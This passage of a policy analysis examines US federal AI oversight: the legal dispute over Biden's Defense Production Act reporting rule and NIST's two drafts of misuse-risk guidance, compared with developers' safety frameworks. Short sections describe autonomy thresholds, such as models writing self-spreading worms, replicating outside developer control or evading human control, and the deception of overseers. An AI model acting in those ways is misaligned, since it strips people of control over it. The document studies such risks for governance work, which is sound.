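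Republican politicians challenged the order soon after Biden signed it. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called his use of the Act inconsistent and concerning. She pointed out that he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states argued in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce that the Act let the government promote production but not serve as a gatekeeper for a new technology.

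Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, set out the legal case at a House hearing in March 2024 (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). He said that the US led the world in AI, so there was no threat to its supply, and that even if there had been one, reports would produce only paperwork, not more AI. He also argued that the president could not use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was then considering 28 bills on AI.

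Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, added that AI was not a temporary emergency, so the new powers had no natural end. She also worried about the security of the reports. Hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before, and a government list of large computing clusters could show foreign adversaries what to attack.

The order's defenders at the hearing mostly addressed the point about Congress. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, argued that the president had to act on an urgent subject because Congress was failing to. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution likewise said that Biden had turned to the Defense Production Act in the absence of legislation. These arguments support doing something about AI, but Congress's inaction does not expand what the Act authorizes.

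The wording of section 705 is a better reply, since the section grants a power to gather information and does not require each request to increase production. In a memo, the Institute for Law & AI called the public arguments against the order "legally dubious", including the claims that the Act is only about production and that AI is not a national emergency. But it still thought the order raised potentially troubling questions of executive overreach. A Lawfare article was more critical, arguing that using Title VII of the Act, which contains section 705, to govern frontier models went against the title's intended marginal role.

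In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) made the fullest case against the order. She accepted that section 705 gives the president broad discretion, but argued that he may use it only to carry out the Act's purposes, which centre on making goods and services available for national defence. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court had looked for a clear connection between an executive order and the purposes of the statute behind it, and Mehra thought Biden's order lacked one. She added that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a statute as granting powers of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly meant to grant them.

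Part of Mehra's argument rests on the wrong passages. She quoted the order's general statements of purpose and principle to show that the reporting duty was about ethics, bias and the labelling of AI content. The duty itself, in Section 4.2(a), covers the security of training, the protection of weights, and tests for dangers such as biological weapons and software exploits, which are much closer to national defence. Mehra also thought that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. On that view, the government could lawfully require some such reports if it tied them closely enough to defence.

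BIS had tried to make that connection in its proposed rule four months earlier. It argued that arms manufacturers and cybersecurity firms would need to build dual-use foundation models into their products, so the government had to know who was developing such models and whether the models were reliable and secure against attack. BIS also argued that the government had to prepare the defence industry for the possibility that adversaries would use the models to develop weapons. Only this last reason closely resembles the concern about misuse in developers' frameworks. Because of the rule's legal basis, BIS justified a safety measure largely as a study of defence suppliers.

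No court appears to have settled the question. The Institute for Law & AI knew of no lawsuit when it wrote its memo, and Mehra was still discussing a hypothetical challenge in the month the order ended.

### The proposed rule and the end of the reporting duty

BIS began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. It did not publish the list of recipients. In *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), Bloomberg Law had expected the order to cover companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

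On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed replacing this single survey with regular reporting. Every quarter, anyone covered by the rule would email BIS about training runs and computing clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the recipient would have 30 days to answer. The recipient would also have to correct incomplete answers within 14 days and respond to requests for clarification within seven.

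BIS proposed questions on the subjects listed in section 4.2(a) and added a general category for other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. The questions on red-teaming left out the order's reference to NIST guidance. If BIS had adopted that wording, companies would have had to report relevant tests whether or not they followed NIST's methods.

The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. Its definition of a company included universities and research centres. But BIS estimated that only between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the survey would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. After reporting, a company would have had to confirm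 each quarter that it had no new activity to declare, and could have stopped after seven such quarters in a row.

BIS kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations and planned a separate survey for biological models. For clusters, it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. The proposed trigger was "any AI model training run" above the computing threshold, whether or not the model had dangerous capabilities. The rule kept the order's definition but used it to describe the models that BIS would ask about after a company gave notice.

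Little is known about what companies told the government. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on 30 October, said that companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, large computing clusters and plans to train powerful models. The department gave a similar account. Neither account named the companies or described a result. BIS treated the reports as confidential business information under the Defense Production Act, so outsiders could not tell whether any company had found a dangerous capability or whether officials had acted on a report.

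BIS had not finalized its rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind both the existing reports and the proposed quarterly ones. The Defense Production Act was unchanged, so a later president could try to use it in the same way.

The Commerce Department also included a computing threshold for AI models in export controls it issued in January 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). That rule did not last either, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the department announced on 13 May that it was rescinding it.

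Biden's use of the Defense Production Act became relevant again in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that Biden's reporting duty made it harder for the company to claim that the Act did not apply to AI at all. But Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which can force companies to accept and prioritise government contracts. Rozenshtein considered this power far more coercive than the reporting requirements that Republicans had called overreach.

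## Risk thresholds and threat profiles in NIST's first draft, July 2024

Biden's order required companies to report on "safety objectives" but did not specify them. In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute proposed seven in NIST AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse. Unlike the reporting duty, the draft covered what a developer should do about a dangerous model, including when to stop work on it. It also contains the strongest evidence that federal guidance borrowed from developers, because the institute cited companies' safety policies. The comparisons here use this first draft, which NIST revised in January 2025.

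### How the draft works

The seven objectives follow a model from the planning stage until after its release:

1. Anticipate potential misuse risk.
2. Establish plans for managing it.
3. Manage the risk that someone steals the model.
4. Measure misuse risk.
5. Ensure that misuse risk is under control before deploying the model.
6. Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment.
7. Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk.

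The draft lists 21 practices under these objectives. Each comes with recommendations for carrying it out, and all but one also have a list of documentation that could show outsiders whether the developer had done so. For example, practice 1.1 is to keep a list of threat profiles, each describing a way someone might misuse the model. The institute recommended that every profile specify the dangerous capabilities, who might use them and for what harmful task. It suggested consulting outside experts to find gaps in the list, perhaps by letting them experiment freely with a model. As documentation, the developer could share the list, its reasons for choosing those profiles and a description of the experts' role.

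Most of the later practices depend on the threat profiles. For each profile, a developer estimates how much harm successful misuse would cause and how often people might attempt it. The developer then sets a risk threshold, the level of risk it considers unacceptable. Before training a model, the developer forecasts its capabilities and checks whether the risk from theft would exceed the threshold. After training, the developer measures the capabilities and has red teams attack the safeguards. The developer releases the model only if the remaining risk is within the threshold.

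The institute limited the draft to deliberate misuse, leaving out accidents, bias and false outputs. It warned that risk estimates are based on weak measurements. A model may do well on a test and still be of little use to an attacker who lacks the equipment to make a weapon or the means to deliver it. Developers also had few good methods for judging whether their safeguards would work in real conditions.

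### Where the institute cited developers

Three of the draft's 50 endnotes cite companies' own policies or test reports. The most important is note 18, on the list of threat profiles. It cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the *AGI Readiness Policy* of Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming.

Of these, Anthropic's 2023 policy is a particularly close match. In an appendix on misuse, Anthropic planned to define "which actors, with what goals, might try to execute what type of attack", along with their methods and targets and the likelihood and consequences of an attack. It would use these "threat models" to decide which capabilities would raise the risk too far, and then design tests for those capabilities. The institute's threat profiles contain the same main elements and serve the same purpose. The explicit citation and the shared structure are both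 evidence that the institute borrowed from the policy, making this the best-supported case of borrowing in the draft.

The institute probably borrowed a way of applying threat modelling to AI, since the method itself is older. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that the term "threat model" comes from security. The endnote citing the four policies follows the item about publishing the list, not the instructions for writing a profile, so the drafters may have cited them mainly as examples of what a published list could look like.

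Note 27, on monitoring a released model for misuse, cites safety policies or updates from Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Inflection and OpenAI. The draft borrows from developers here too, although the British government had helped to prompt some of these documents, which companies prepared for the UK's AI safety summit in 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a similar statement that the institute did not cite, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for such policies.

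The draft recommends publishing the methods and results of tests done before release. In support, the institute cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4, Anthropic's on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Google DeepMind paper on testing for dangerous capabilities in note 32. OpenAI published its report in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments, so at least one developer was already following this practice.

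### Five practices compared

The institute cited no developer for its rules on when to halt development or withhold a model, so any argument that it borrowed them must be based on the content of the rules. The table compares five practices with the three main frameworks, including Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and grades each match by the kinds of evidence described earlier.

| Practice | Safety Institute, July 2024 | Developers, 2023–24 | Evidence of borrowing |
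|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3: forecast capabilities before training | "Estimate the model's capabilities of concern before it is developed" | Anthropic: "internal forecasts of models' capabilities" before each training run | Mere resemblance |
| 2.1: name an unacceptable level of risk | "a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable" | Anthropic: an increase in risk "past an unacceptable threshold" | Mere resemblance |
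| 3.2: hold back development until theft risk is under control | "Adjust or halt further development" | Anthropic: "pause training"; Google DeepMind: "put on hold" | Same structure of rules |
| 4.1: test the model at its best | Systems "reasonably optimized for performance on the evaluation task" | Anthropic: "close to our best capabilities elicitation techniques"; OpenAI: "worst known case" | Same structure of rules |
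| 5.3: deploy only within tolerance, with a margin | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed"; "a margin of safety" | OpenAI: release only at "medium" or below; Google DeepMind: "adequate safety buffer" | Same structure for the release rule, mere resemblance for the margin |

Practice 3.2 is the closest match of the five. Before developing a model, a company combines its forecast of the model's dangerous capabilities with the probability that someone will steal the model. If the result exceeds the company's threshold, the company adjusts or halts development until its security is good enough.

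Anthropic had linked security to training in the same way. It reasoned that merely possessing a powerful model could be dangerous, because someone could steal it and use it to cause harm, so the company had to have its security ready before it continued training. The White House commitments included no promise to pause, so they cannot be the source of this rule.

Another possible source for the rule is the UK government's 2023 paper *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. Its section on *Responsible capability scaling* lists preparations to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a risk threshold before the agreed precautions are in place. That passage refers to precautions in general, whereas Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Safety Institute all made protection against theft a condition of further development. The institute therefore probably took the rule from the developers'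 frameworks, perhaps with the British paper as a second influence.

The institute's version is looser than Anthropic's because it let a company "adjust" its plans without stopping. In this respect it is closer to Google DeepMind's framework, which allowed the company to add protocols, such as more precise tests, instead of pausing work. All three probably drew their security advice from RAND. The institute cited RAND's report on protecting model weights, Anthropic had consulted its authors, and Google DeepMind matched its security levels to RAND's.

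A developer can underestimate a model by testing it with poor instructions or without useful software tools. The institute recommended testing what an attacker with the model's weights and such tools could achieve, and allowing for any further effort the attacker might make. Anthropic had given the same reason for its own rule: it wanted to avoid underestimating what someone could get from a stolen model. OpenAI went further in one respect by promising to test versions that it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse and left without safeguards.

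The institute and Anthropic also both allowed cheap tests first, with more expensive ones if the results suggested danger. For the cheap tests, however, the institute cited academic work, including a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. The combination of rules suggests that the institute drew on Anthropic's framework, but less strongly than the rule on theft does.

Anthropic promised to forecast a model's capabilities before every training run. *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS's comparison of British guidance with company policy, recommended forecasts "following Anthropic's example". But the Safety Institute's method was to compare a planned model with similar models that a developer had already tested. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had proposed testing weaker models before a large training run, so their paper is at least as likely a source for this method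 as Anthropic's promise.

OpenAI's framework may also have influenced the institute's planning advice. OpenAI wanted an internal "preparedness roadmap" because some precautions take a long time to put in place. Practice 2.2 of the draft recommends a "roadmap" showing which precautions will be feasible and when. The two roadmaps have the same purpose, although the word is so common that its use in both documents is weak evidence of influence.

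In practice 5.3, the margin of safety is the gap between a model's estimated risk at release and the most risk the company will accept. It allows for attackers learning new ways to use the model or get round its safeguards. Anthropic's sixfold buffer had a different main purpose, which was to stop training from overshooting a dangerous level between tests. Safety margins are also common in engineering.

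Practice 2.1, on unacceptable risk, is less like the developers' frameworks than its vocabulary suggests. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold concerns the likelihood and severity of harm. As an example of a risk threshold, Koessler and colleagues give a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. They found that the three main developers had capability thresholds but apparently no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds" but defined them by capability.

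The institute cited a paper by Koessler and colleagues in recommending risk thresholds. According to that paper, developers did not yet have the kind of threshold the institute was recommending. Governments did have earlier texts to draw on. NIST had advised organisations to define "risk tolerances" in January 2023, and the UK paper used the phrase "risk thresholds". The Seoul commitments let companies define their thresholds by capability or by estimated risk.

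One detail in practice 2.1 resembles Anthropic's policy. The institute told developers to consider whether a model would make a harmful task cheaper, let more people accomplish it, or increase its scale or quality. Anthropic's list was "proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". Both lists include lower costs and wider access, but anyone studying how a tool helps criminals would probably consider those two factors even without having read Anthropic's policy.

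### What the institute left out

The draft contains no fixed capability tiers like Anthropic's ASLs, OpenAI's four levels or Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. A company using such tiers decides in advance what a model with a given ability will require. Under the draft, it instead judges the risk for each threat profile. Anthropic has since given its tiers less prominence. In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, the main sections cover industry recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and the notes on ASLs are in an appendix.

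The draft also sets no fixed testing schedule, and suggests measuring capabilities "periodically" if forecasts are uncertain. Anthropic, by contrast, had promised new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI after any increase of more than twofold, while Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an August 2024 comparison, listed the timing and frequency of tests among eight elements that the frameworks shared. The draft has a clearer counterpart to most of the others, including protection of weights and conditions for halting.

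The draft's largest omission is model autonomy. In one of Anthropic's sample tests, a model had to write a simple worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that would install a working AI agent on each computer it reached. Google DeepMind's autonomy threshold was the ability to acquire resources and use them to run more copies of a model on rented hardware. OpenAI rated a model critical if it could survive and replicate outside the company's control with minimal instruction.

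OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for AI that carries out AI research, and the draft has no equivalent. OpenAI's critical level included a model that could independently find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency. Google DeepMind had one threshold for a model that could speed up AI research considerably, for example by tripling the pace of improvements in algorithms, and another for a model that could automate the whole process cheaply.

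The draft's focus on misuse does not fully explain why it omits autonomy and AI research, because the institute could have included either as a threat profile without covering accidents. Google DeepMind classified both as misuse risks, since someone could deliberately use a self-replicating model or use a model that does AI research to build dangerous systems. OpenAI likewise said that autonomy would help people carry out misuse at scale.

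The draft is also narrower here than the order behind it. The order's definition of dual-use foundation models included those that permit the evasion of human control, and its interim list of test results included self-replication. The institute repeated the definition, but when it introduced the risks of misuse, it wrote only that models might "aid deception and obfuscation". Its example threat profiles cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and sexual imagery, but not deception or obfuscation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) that separate guidance was needed on accidents and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

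Companies have continued to treat loss of control as a distinct danger. It is one of three areas in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and one of four kinds of risk in Anthropic's (2026) proposal for legal duties on developers.

### What the institute added

Besides catastrophic risks, the draft covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The developers' frameworks dealt with rarer events on a much larger scale, and Anthropic addressed less extreme harms in other policies. The institute's advice applies only to large general-purpose models, although an endnote acknowledges that smaller, specialised image generators can also cause harm.

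Several additions would have given outsiders more ways to find and report problems. Citing an academic proposal, the institute recommended a safe harbour for researchers, meaning a public promise not to sue them or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. Anthropic's policy included a channel for reporting vulnerabilities but no such promise.

Bounties, or payments to people who find flaws, were a smaller step beyond the frameworks, and the institute probably took the idea from the July 2023 commitments. Anthropic had mentioned bug bounties as part of its computer security, and the commitments extended them to unsafe behaviour by AI systems. The institute applied them specifically to flaws that could enable misuse.

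The institute also recommended that companies share confirmed cases of misuse with bodies such as public incident databases. Anthropic had promised to disclose incidents to other AI companies once it reached ASL-3, but the public would not necessarily learn of them.

Finally, the institute wanted companies to report regularly on their precautions to people who were independent of the model's development and could hold the company to account, for instance by making failings public. Anthropic's reports went to its own board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI came closer by promising independent audits of its test results, but it did not promise that auditors could publish their findings.

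### The same model under the draft and under OpenAI's framework

Suppose a company develops Model X, which cuts the time a novice needs to turn a publicly known software flaw into a working attack from ten hours to four. It cannot find new flaws in well-defended systems or carry out an attack by itself.

Under OpenAI's December 2023 framework, Model X would fairly clearly rate medium on cybersecurity. That rating applied to models that made people, including unskilled attackers using known methods, much more productive at important parts of an attack, for example by more than doubling their speed. Model X makes novices two and a half times as fast. To rate high, it would have to break into hardened targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. A medium rating would allow OpenAI to release Model X even if its safeguards did nothing to reduce the risk.

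Under the institute's draft, the company would first write a threat profile. An extortionist with little training might use Model X to attack a small business and lock its files. The company would then estimate how much the model added to the harm. The institute did not require a numerical estimate, but invented figures make the reasoning easier to follow. Imagine that 1,000 people a year try this, that the model raises their success rate from 2% to 5%, and that each successful attack costs $100,000:

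1,000 × (0.05 − 0.02) × $100,000 = $3 million of added harm a year

Whether this risk is acceptable depends on the company's threshold. If Company A accepts up to $10 million a year for this profile, it can release the model as it is. Company B, with a limit of $1 million, would need stronger safeguards. If red-team tests showed that filters and account bans would prevent 80% of the added attacks, the estimate would fall to $600,000, which is $400,000 below Company B's limit.

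If Company B let anyone download the model's weights, users could run it without those filters and bans, and the estimate would return to $3 million. The company would therefore have to keep the weights private to stay within its threshold. OpenAI's framework would not require this, because Model X rates medium even without safeguards.

A competitor's model could also change the answer. The institute told developers to compare a model with an attacker's other resources, including other AI models. If a rival already sold a model as helpful as Model X, the added harm might be close to zero, and Company B could release its own without new safeguards. Anthropic had excluded other companies' language models from its comparison to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which each company justifies a dangerous release by pointing to the others.

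Now suppose Model Y can carry out the whole attack from a detailed plan. OpenAI would rate it high and could not release it until safeguards brought the rating down to medium. Under the draft, Company A could release Model Y without further safeguards if it estimated the added harm at less than $10 million a year. The draft is therefore stricter than OpenAI's framework in the case of Company B and Model X, but more permissive in the case of Company A and Model Y.

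OpenAI has since had to prepare for models more like the second. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into deliberately vulnerable systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the high level.

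### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Company A and Company B can have identical models and evidence, follow the draft faithfully and still make opposite decisions about release. The extortionist's victims have no say in either threshold, although they are the ones harmed if a company is too permissive. The company earns money from the release, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to decide after the fact that a risk is acceptable. Setting a threshold in advance can help, but it also gives a company a reason to produce a low risk estimate.

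In the draft, the institute weakened the first benefit by advising companies to weigh a model's benefits against its risks and to refine their thresholds as circumstances changed, including when expected benefits increased. Raising a threshold is reasonable if a model turns out to be unusually good at repairing software flaws. But Company A could also raise its threshold shortly before a profitable release and still follow the guidance.

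In some other industries, public authorities set the limit. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set such limits for AI.

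NIST had no power to impose a limit, and there were practical reasons not to suggest one. Nobody had data on AI-assisted attacks comparable to aviation regulators' long records of flights and failures, so a federal number could have looked far more precise than the evidence behind it. Leaving the choice to companies also let the guidance cover very different products.

Developers had also set their own thresholds in their frameworks, and they still do. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. But the frameworks' capability thresholds give outsiders something fairly specific to check. They can test whether a model carries out an attack without human help more easily than whether it adds $3 million of harm a year.

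For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The institute instead recommended that companies compare their models with risk thresholds directly, even though its draft acknowledged how hard such risks were to measure. If companies published their thresholds as part of the suggested documentation, outsiders could at least see, for example, that one company tolerated ten times as much risk as another. But the institute also allowed companies to share that documentation only with selected parties, and it could not require them to share it at all.

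## Marginal risk and matched safeguards in NIST's second draft, January 2025

In the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked each company to decide how much risk it would accept from each kind of misuse. The institute dropped that request in the second draft, published on 15 January 2025, and instead asked companies to estimate how much a model adds to existing risk and to plan safeguards that match the model's abilities. It also removed its general citation of developers' safety frameworks, although some of the new advice on safeguards is closer to those frameworks than the old advice was.

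### What marginal risk measures

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. The institute limited the second draft to this "additional or novel misuse risk". It had already told developers in July 2024 to compare a model's help with an attacker's other resources, but it did not use the term "marginal risk" until the second draft. NIST listed the stronger emphasis on marginal risk among the main updates.

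As a formula:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without the model

An appendix on cyberattacks suggests a way to estimate both terms. A company starts with a baseline, the harm that one type of attack causes today, including indirect losses such as downtime and the cost of defences. It then estimates how much the model would increase attackers' output. Automation lets each attacker attempt more attacks, attainment raises the share that succeed, and accessibility lets more people attack.

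In the institute's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period:

marginal risk = 1.25 × baseline − baseline = 0.25 × baseline

For Model X, the hypothetical model that helps novices extort small businesses, this method gives the same $3 million a year as before. Raising the success rate from 2% to 5% multiplies the $2 million baseline by 2.5, to $5 million, which is an increase of $3 million.

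The institute warned that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. Extra targets may be harder to break into than the ones attackers already choose, which would make the increase smaller. Cheaper attacks may also attract new attackers, which would make it larger. A company can also underestimate the harm by assessing each ability separately. If a model increased the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the success rate by 25% each, total harm would rise by about 95% (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95), but adding the three estimates would give only 75%.

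For rare disasters, the institute suggested calculating marginal risk by multiplying the damage a disaster would cause by the increase in its probability. If an attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion and a model raises its yearly probability from 1% to 1.2%, the marginal risk is 0.002 × $10 billion, or $20 million a year.

How much risk a model adds also depends on who the attacker is. In an appendix on chemical and biological weapons, the institute pointed out that some attackers are already likely to succeed by certain routes, as professional laboratories are with known pathogens. A model adds little to their chances but might add a lot to a novice's, so an average across all attackers could hide the increase for novices.

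### The case for counting only what a model adds

The institute did not set out the argument for marginal risk in one place, but its reasoning can be pieced together from the draft:

1. A safeguard is worth having if it prevents harm that would otherwise happen.
2. Most serious attacks are a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. An attacker may still need equipment, materials or a way to deliver a weapon.
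3. For the tasks where a model does help, attackers may already have other tools that serve them as well or better.
4. Restricting the model therefore prevents only the harm that attackers could not have caused without it.
5. Restrictions have costs of their own, including less privacy for users, less access for researchers and obstacles to legitimate work in biology and computer security.

If all five premises are true, a company should base its safeguards on the harm its model adds. Otherwise it could heavily restrict its users without hindering attackers. The third premise is the most open to dispute because it is a factual claim about particular attackers at a particular time. The institute acknowledged that companies often cannot reproduce an attacker's resources, time or expertise, so they may struggle to check this premise.

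The argument matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download. On the marginal view, a developer may release an open model with dangerous abilities if it gives attackers little that they could not already download. Without that comparison, almost any dangerous ability might seem reason enough to withhold the model, because the developer cannot recall it after release. NIST said it had revised the guidelines to apply proportionately to developers of open models. It still suggested that developers consider offering a model through an API, an online service they control, before releasing its weights.

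Anthropic's 2023 policy had also counted only the risk a model adds. However, for its use of marginal risk, the institute cited academic research on open models, a RAND study of biological attacks and a Commerce Department report on open weights. Its baseline also differed from Anthropic's, which excluded other companies' language models. The evidence therefore does not show that the institute took the idea of marginal risk from a developer.

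### How small additions accumulate

The fourth premise concerns one release at a time, and this is the main weakness of the approach. Suppose a company accepts up to $1 million a year of added harm from each release, and each new model raises the success rate of the 1,000 extortion attempts by 0.9 percentage points:

1,000 × 0.009 × $100,000 = $900,000

Each model stays within the company's limit, but after five releases the success rate has risen from 2% to 6.5% and the added harm is $4.5 million a year. The result would be the same if five companies released one model each. If the companies had all measured from the original 2%, the second model would have exceeded the limit, with $1.8 million of added harm.

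The institute told developers to count "existing models" among the tools attackers already have, so the baseline rises with each release. In one of its examples, laboratory studies find that model A, a widely used model, gives "sufficient uplift" for making viruses. The developer of model B then finds that B does much worse than A on related questions, and concludes that B's risk is manageable. "Sufficient" may be a slip for "insufficient", which would make the conclusion much safer. Read literally, though, the example applies marginal risk consistently and shows how one dangerous model can make the next look acceptable.

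Withholding model B protects nobody while model A remains available, which is an argument for the approach. But A's developer might later restrict A, and that would achieve much less if B were already on the market. Anthropic's narrower baseline avoided this problem, but it sometimes meant restricting a model that added nothing to what a rival already sold.

The institute asked companies to update their estimates as they learned about real-world harm, and to compare past predictions with what models had done. A company that did this might notice that attacks had become more common. But the institute did not recommend measuring from a fixed date, so a company could follow the advice while resetting its baseline after every release, and never add up the total increase in risk.

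### What changed between the drafts

The text grew from 19 pages to 58, excluding the final notes, mostly because of three new appendices. The table lists the changes that matter most for a comparison with developers' frameworks.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice 2.1 | Name an unacceptable level of misuse risk | Match expected capabilities to safeguards |
| Practice 3.2, on theft | "Adjust or halt" development until the risk is within set thresholds | "Adjust or halt" after learning of a greater risk, until it is adequately managed |
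| Practice 5.3, on release | Modify, delay or cancel a release if the risk is too high | Modify or delay it |
| Last resort in Appendix B | "Not develop the model at all" | Delay development |
| Glossary | Defines "capability of concern" | Has no such entry |
| Margin of safety | Gap between estimated risk and the company's tolerance | Gap between estimated risk and actual risk |
| Developers' frameworks | Cites four policies on threat profiles | Drops that citation, but cites the Seoul commitments and, in Appendix D, Anthropic's updated policy |

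Under the new practice 2.1, a company should identify the safeguards that each dangerous ability will require, weigh their costs and benefits, and gather evidence that they will be adequate. It should also consider its "risk tolerances", so it still needs some idea of how much risk is too much. But the institute no longer suggested setting and documenting a threshold for each threat profile, which could have given outsiders a way to compare companies' tolerance for risk.

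Both drafts included the advice to "adjust or halt" development in practice 3.2, but its trigger changed. In July, a company was to estimate the risk from theft before development and hold off until that risk was within its thresholds. In January, the institute kept a rule against developing a model that depends on secrecy until security is good enough, but moved it from objective 3's introduction to practice 3.2. Halting became a response to learning that the risk was greater, such as when a company discovers a weakness in its network.

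The changes to Appendix B made its last entry slightly inconsistent. The entry is still about stopping development of a model that presents significant misuse risk, but the strongest step it now describes is a delay. A cautious company could still delay indefinitely, with the same result as abandoning the model, but a less cautious one would no longer find abandonment among the suggested options.

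Other edits gave companies more discretion. In July, the institute had told them to rely on outside experts for red-teaming, but in January it made independence one of several factors to consider. It also replaced the advice to report to independent people who could expose a company's failings with advice to share information with other developers and businesses to advance the science of AI safety.

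In the second draft, the institute now asked companies to publish the results of tests done after release as well as before, and to open their procedures for raising concerns to the public, not just to employees and contractors. It also added a section on other organisations that can reduce misuse, including cloud providers, app stores and websites that host models.

The second draft departs further from the developers' frameworks on loss of control than the first draft did, because the institute removed deception from its introductory list of ways people might misuse a model.

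### The new appendices

Appendix C lists ways to test a model, from multiple-choice questions to laboratory experiments. It distinguishes tests that directly show what a model could do in the real world from those that only compare it with another model or with people. A company can use the comparative tests to estimate marginal risk, but only if it understands the model or people used for comparison.

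Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, describes several types of attacker and the barriers a model might help them overcome, then compares testing methods. The most direct measure of marginal risk is an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with a model's help and others attempt it without. The institute advised examining the best performers as well as the average, because a model that helps most people modestly might help a few a great deal.

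The appendix then divides abilities into three groups according to their legitimate uses and suggests different access rules for each:

- **Mixed dual-use**, such as help with reading scientific literature: basic identity checks and monitoring.
- **High-impact dual-use**, such as laboratory assistance: proof that the user belongs to a suitable institution, and closer monitoring.
- **Predominantly harmful**, such as help with evading security controls: highly restricted access and continuous monitoring.

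Appendix E applies the guidance to cyberattacks. Its most distinctive suggestion is to release a highly capable model to defenders first, an approach that also appears in Trump's June 2026 order. A developer could give verified organisations early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, so they could fix some flaws before attackers got the same help. The institute cautioned that organisations are often slow to install fixes and that many older systems can no longer receive them. A few weeks' head start might therefore do little for a hospital with obsolete equipment, even if it protected a large software company.

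In July, the institute had already suggested starting with a limited audience and widening access gradually, but mainly to watch for misuse, whereas Appendix E gave the early users a task.

### Closer to the frameworks in planning, further away in consequences

Developers' frameworks consist largely of if-then rules. If a model has a dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and without them it must stop or hold back the model. The second draft moved closer to these frameworks on matching safeguards to dangerous abilities, but further from them on stopping or holding back a model that lacks those safeguards.

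The first objective in the July draft began with threat profiles, moved to estimates of harm and ended with a forecast of the model's abilities. The January draft put the forecast first. A company would predict what a model could do, build threat profiles around those abilities and decide in advance which safeguards each ability required. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels worked in roughly this way, although the institute let each company choose the abilities and safeguards. Appendix D came closer to Anthropic's system by suggesting specific safeguards for particular groups of abilities, but it grouped abilities by how many legitimate uses they have, whereas Anthropic's levels rose with the danger of the model.

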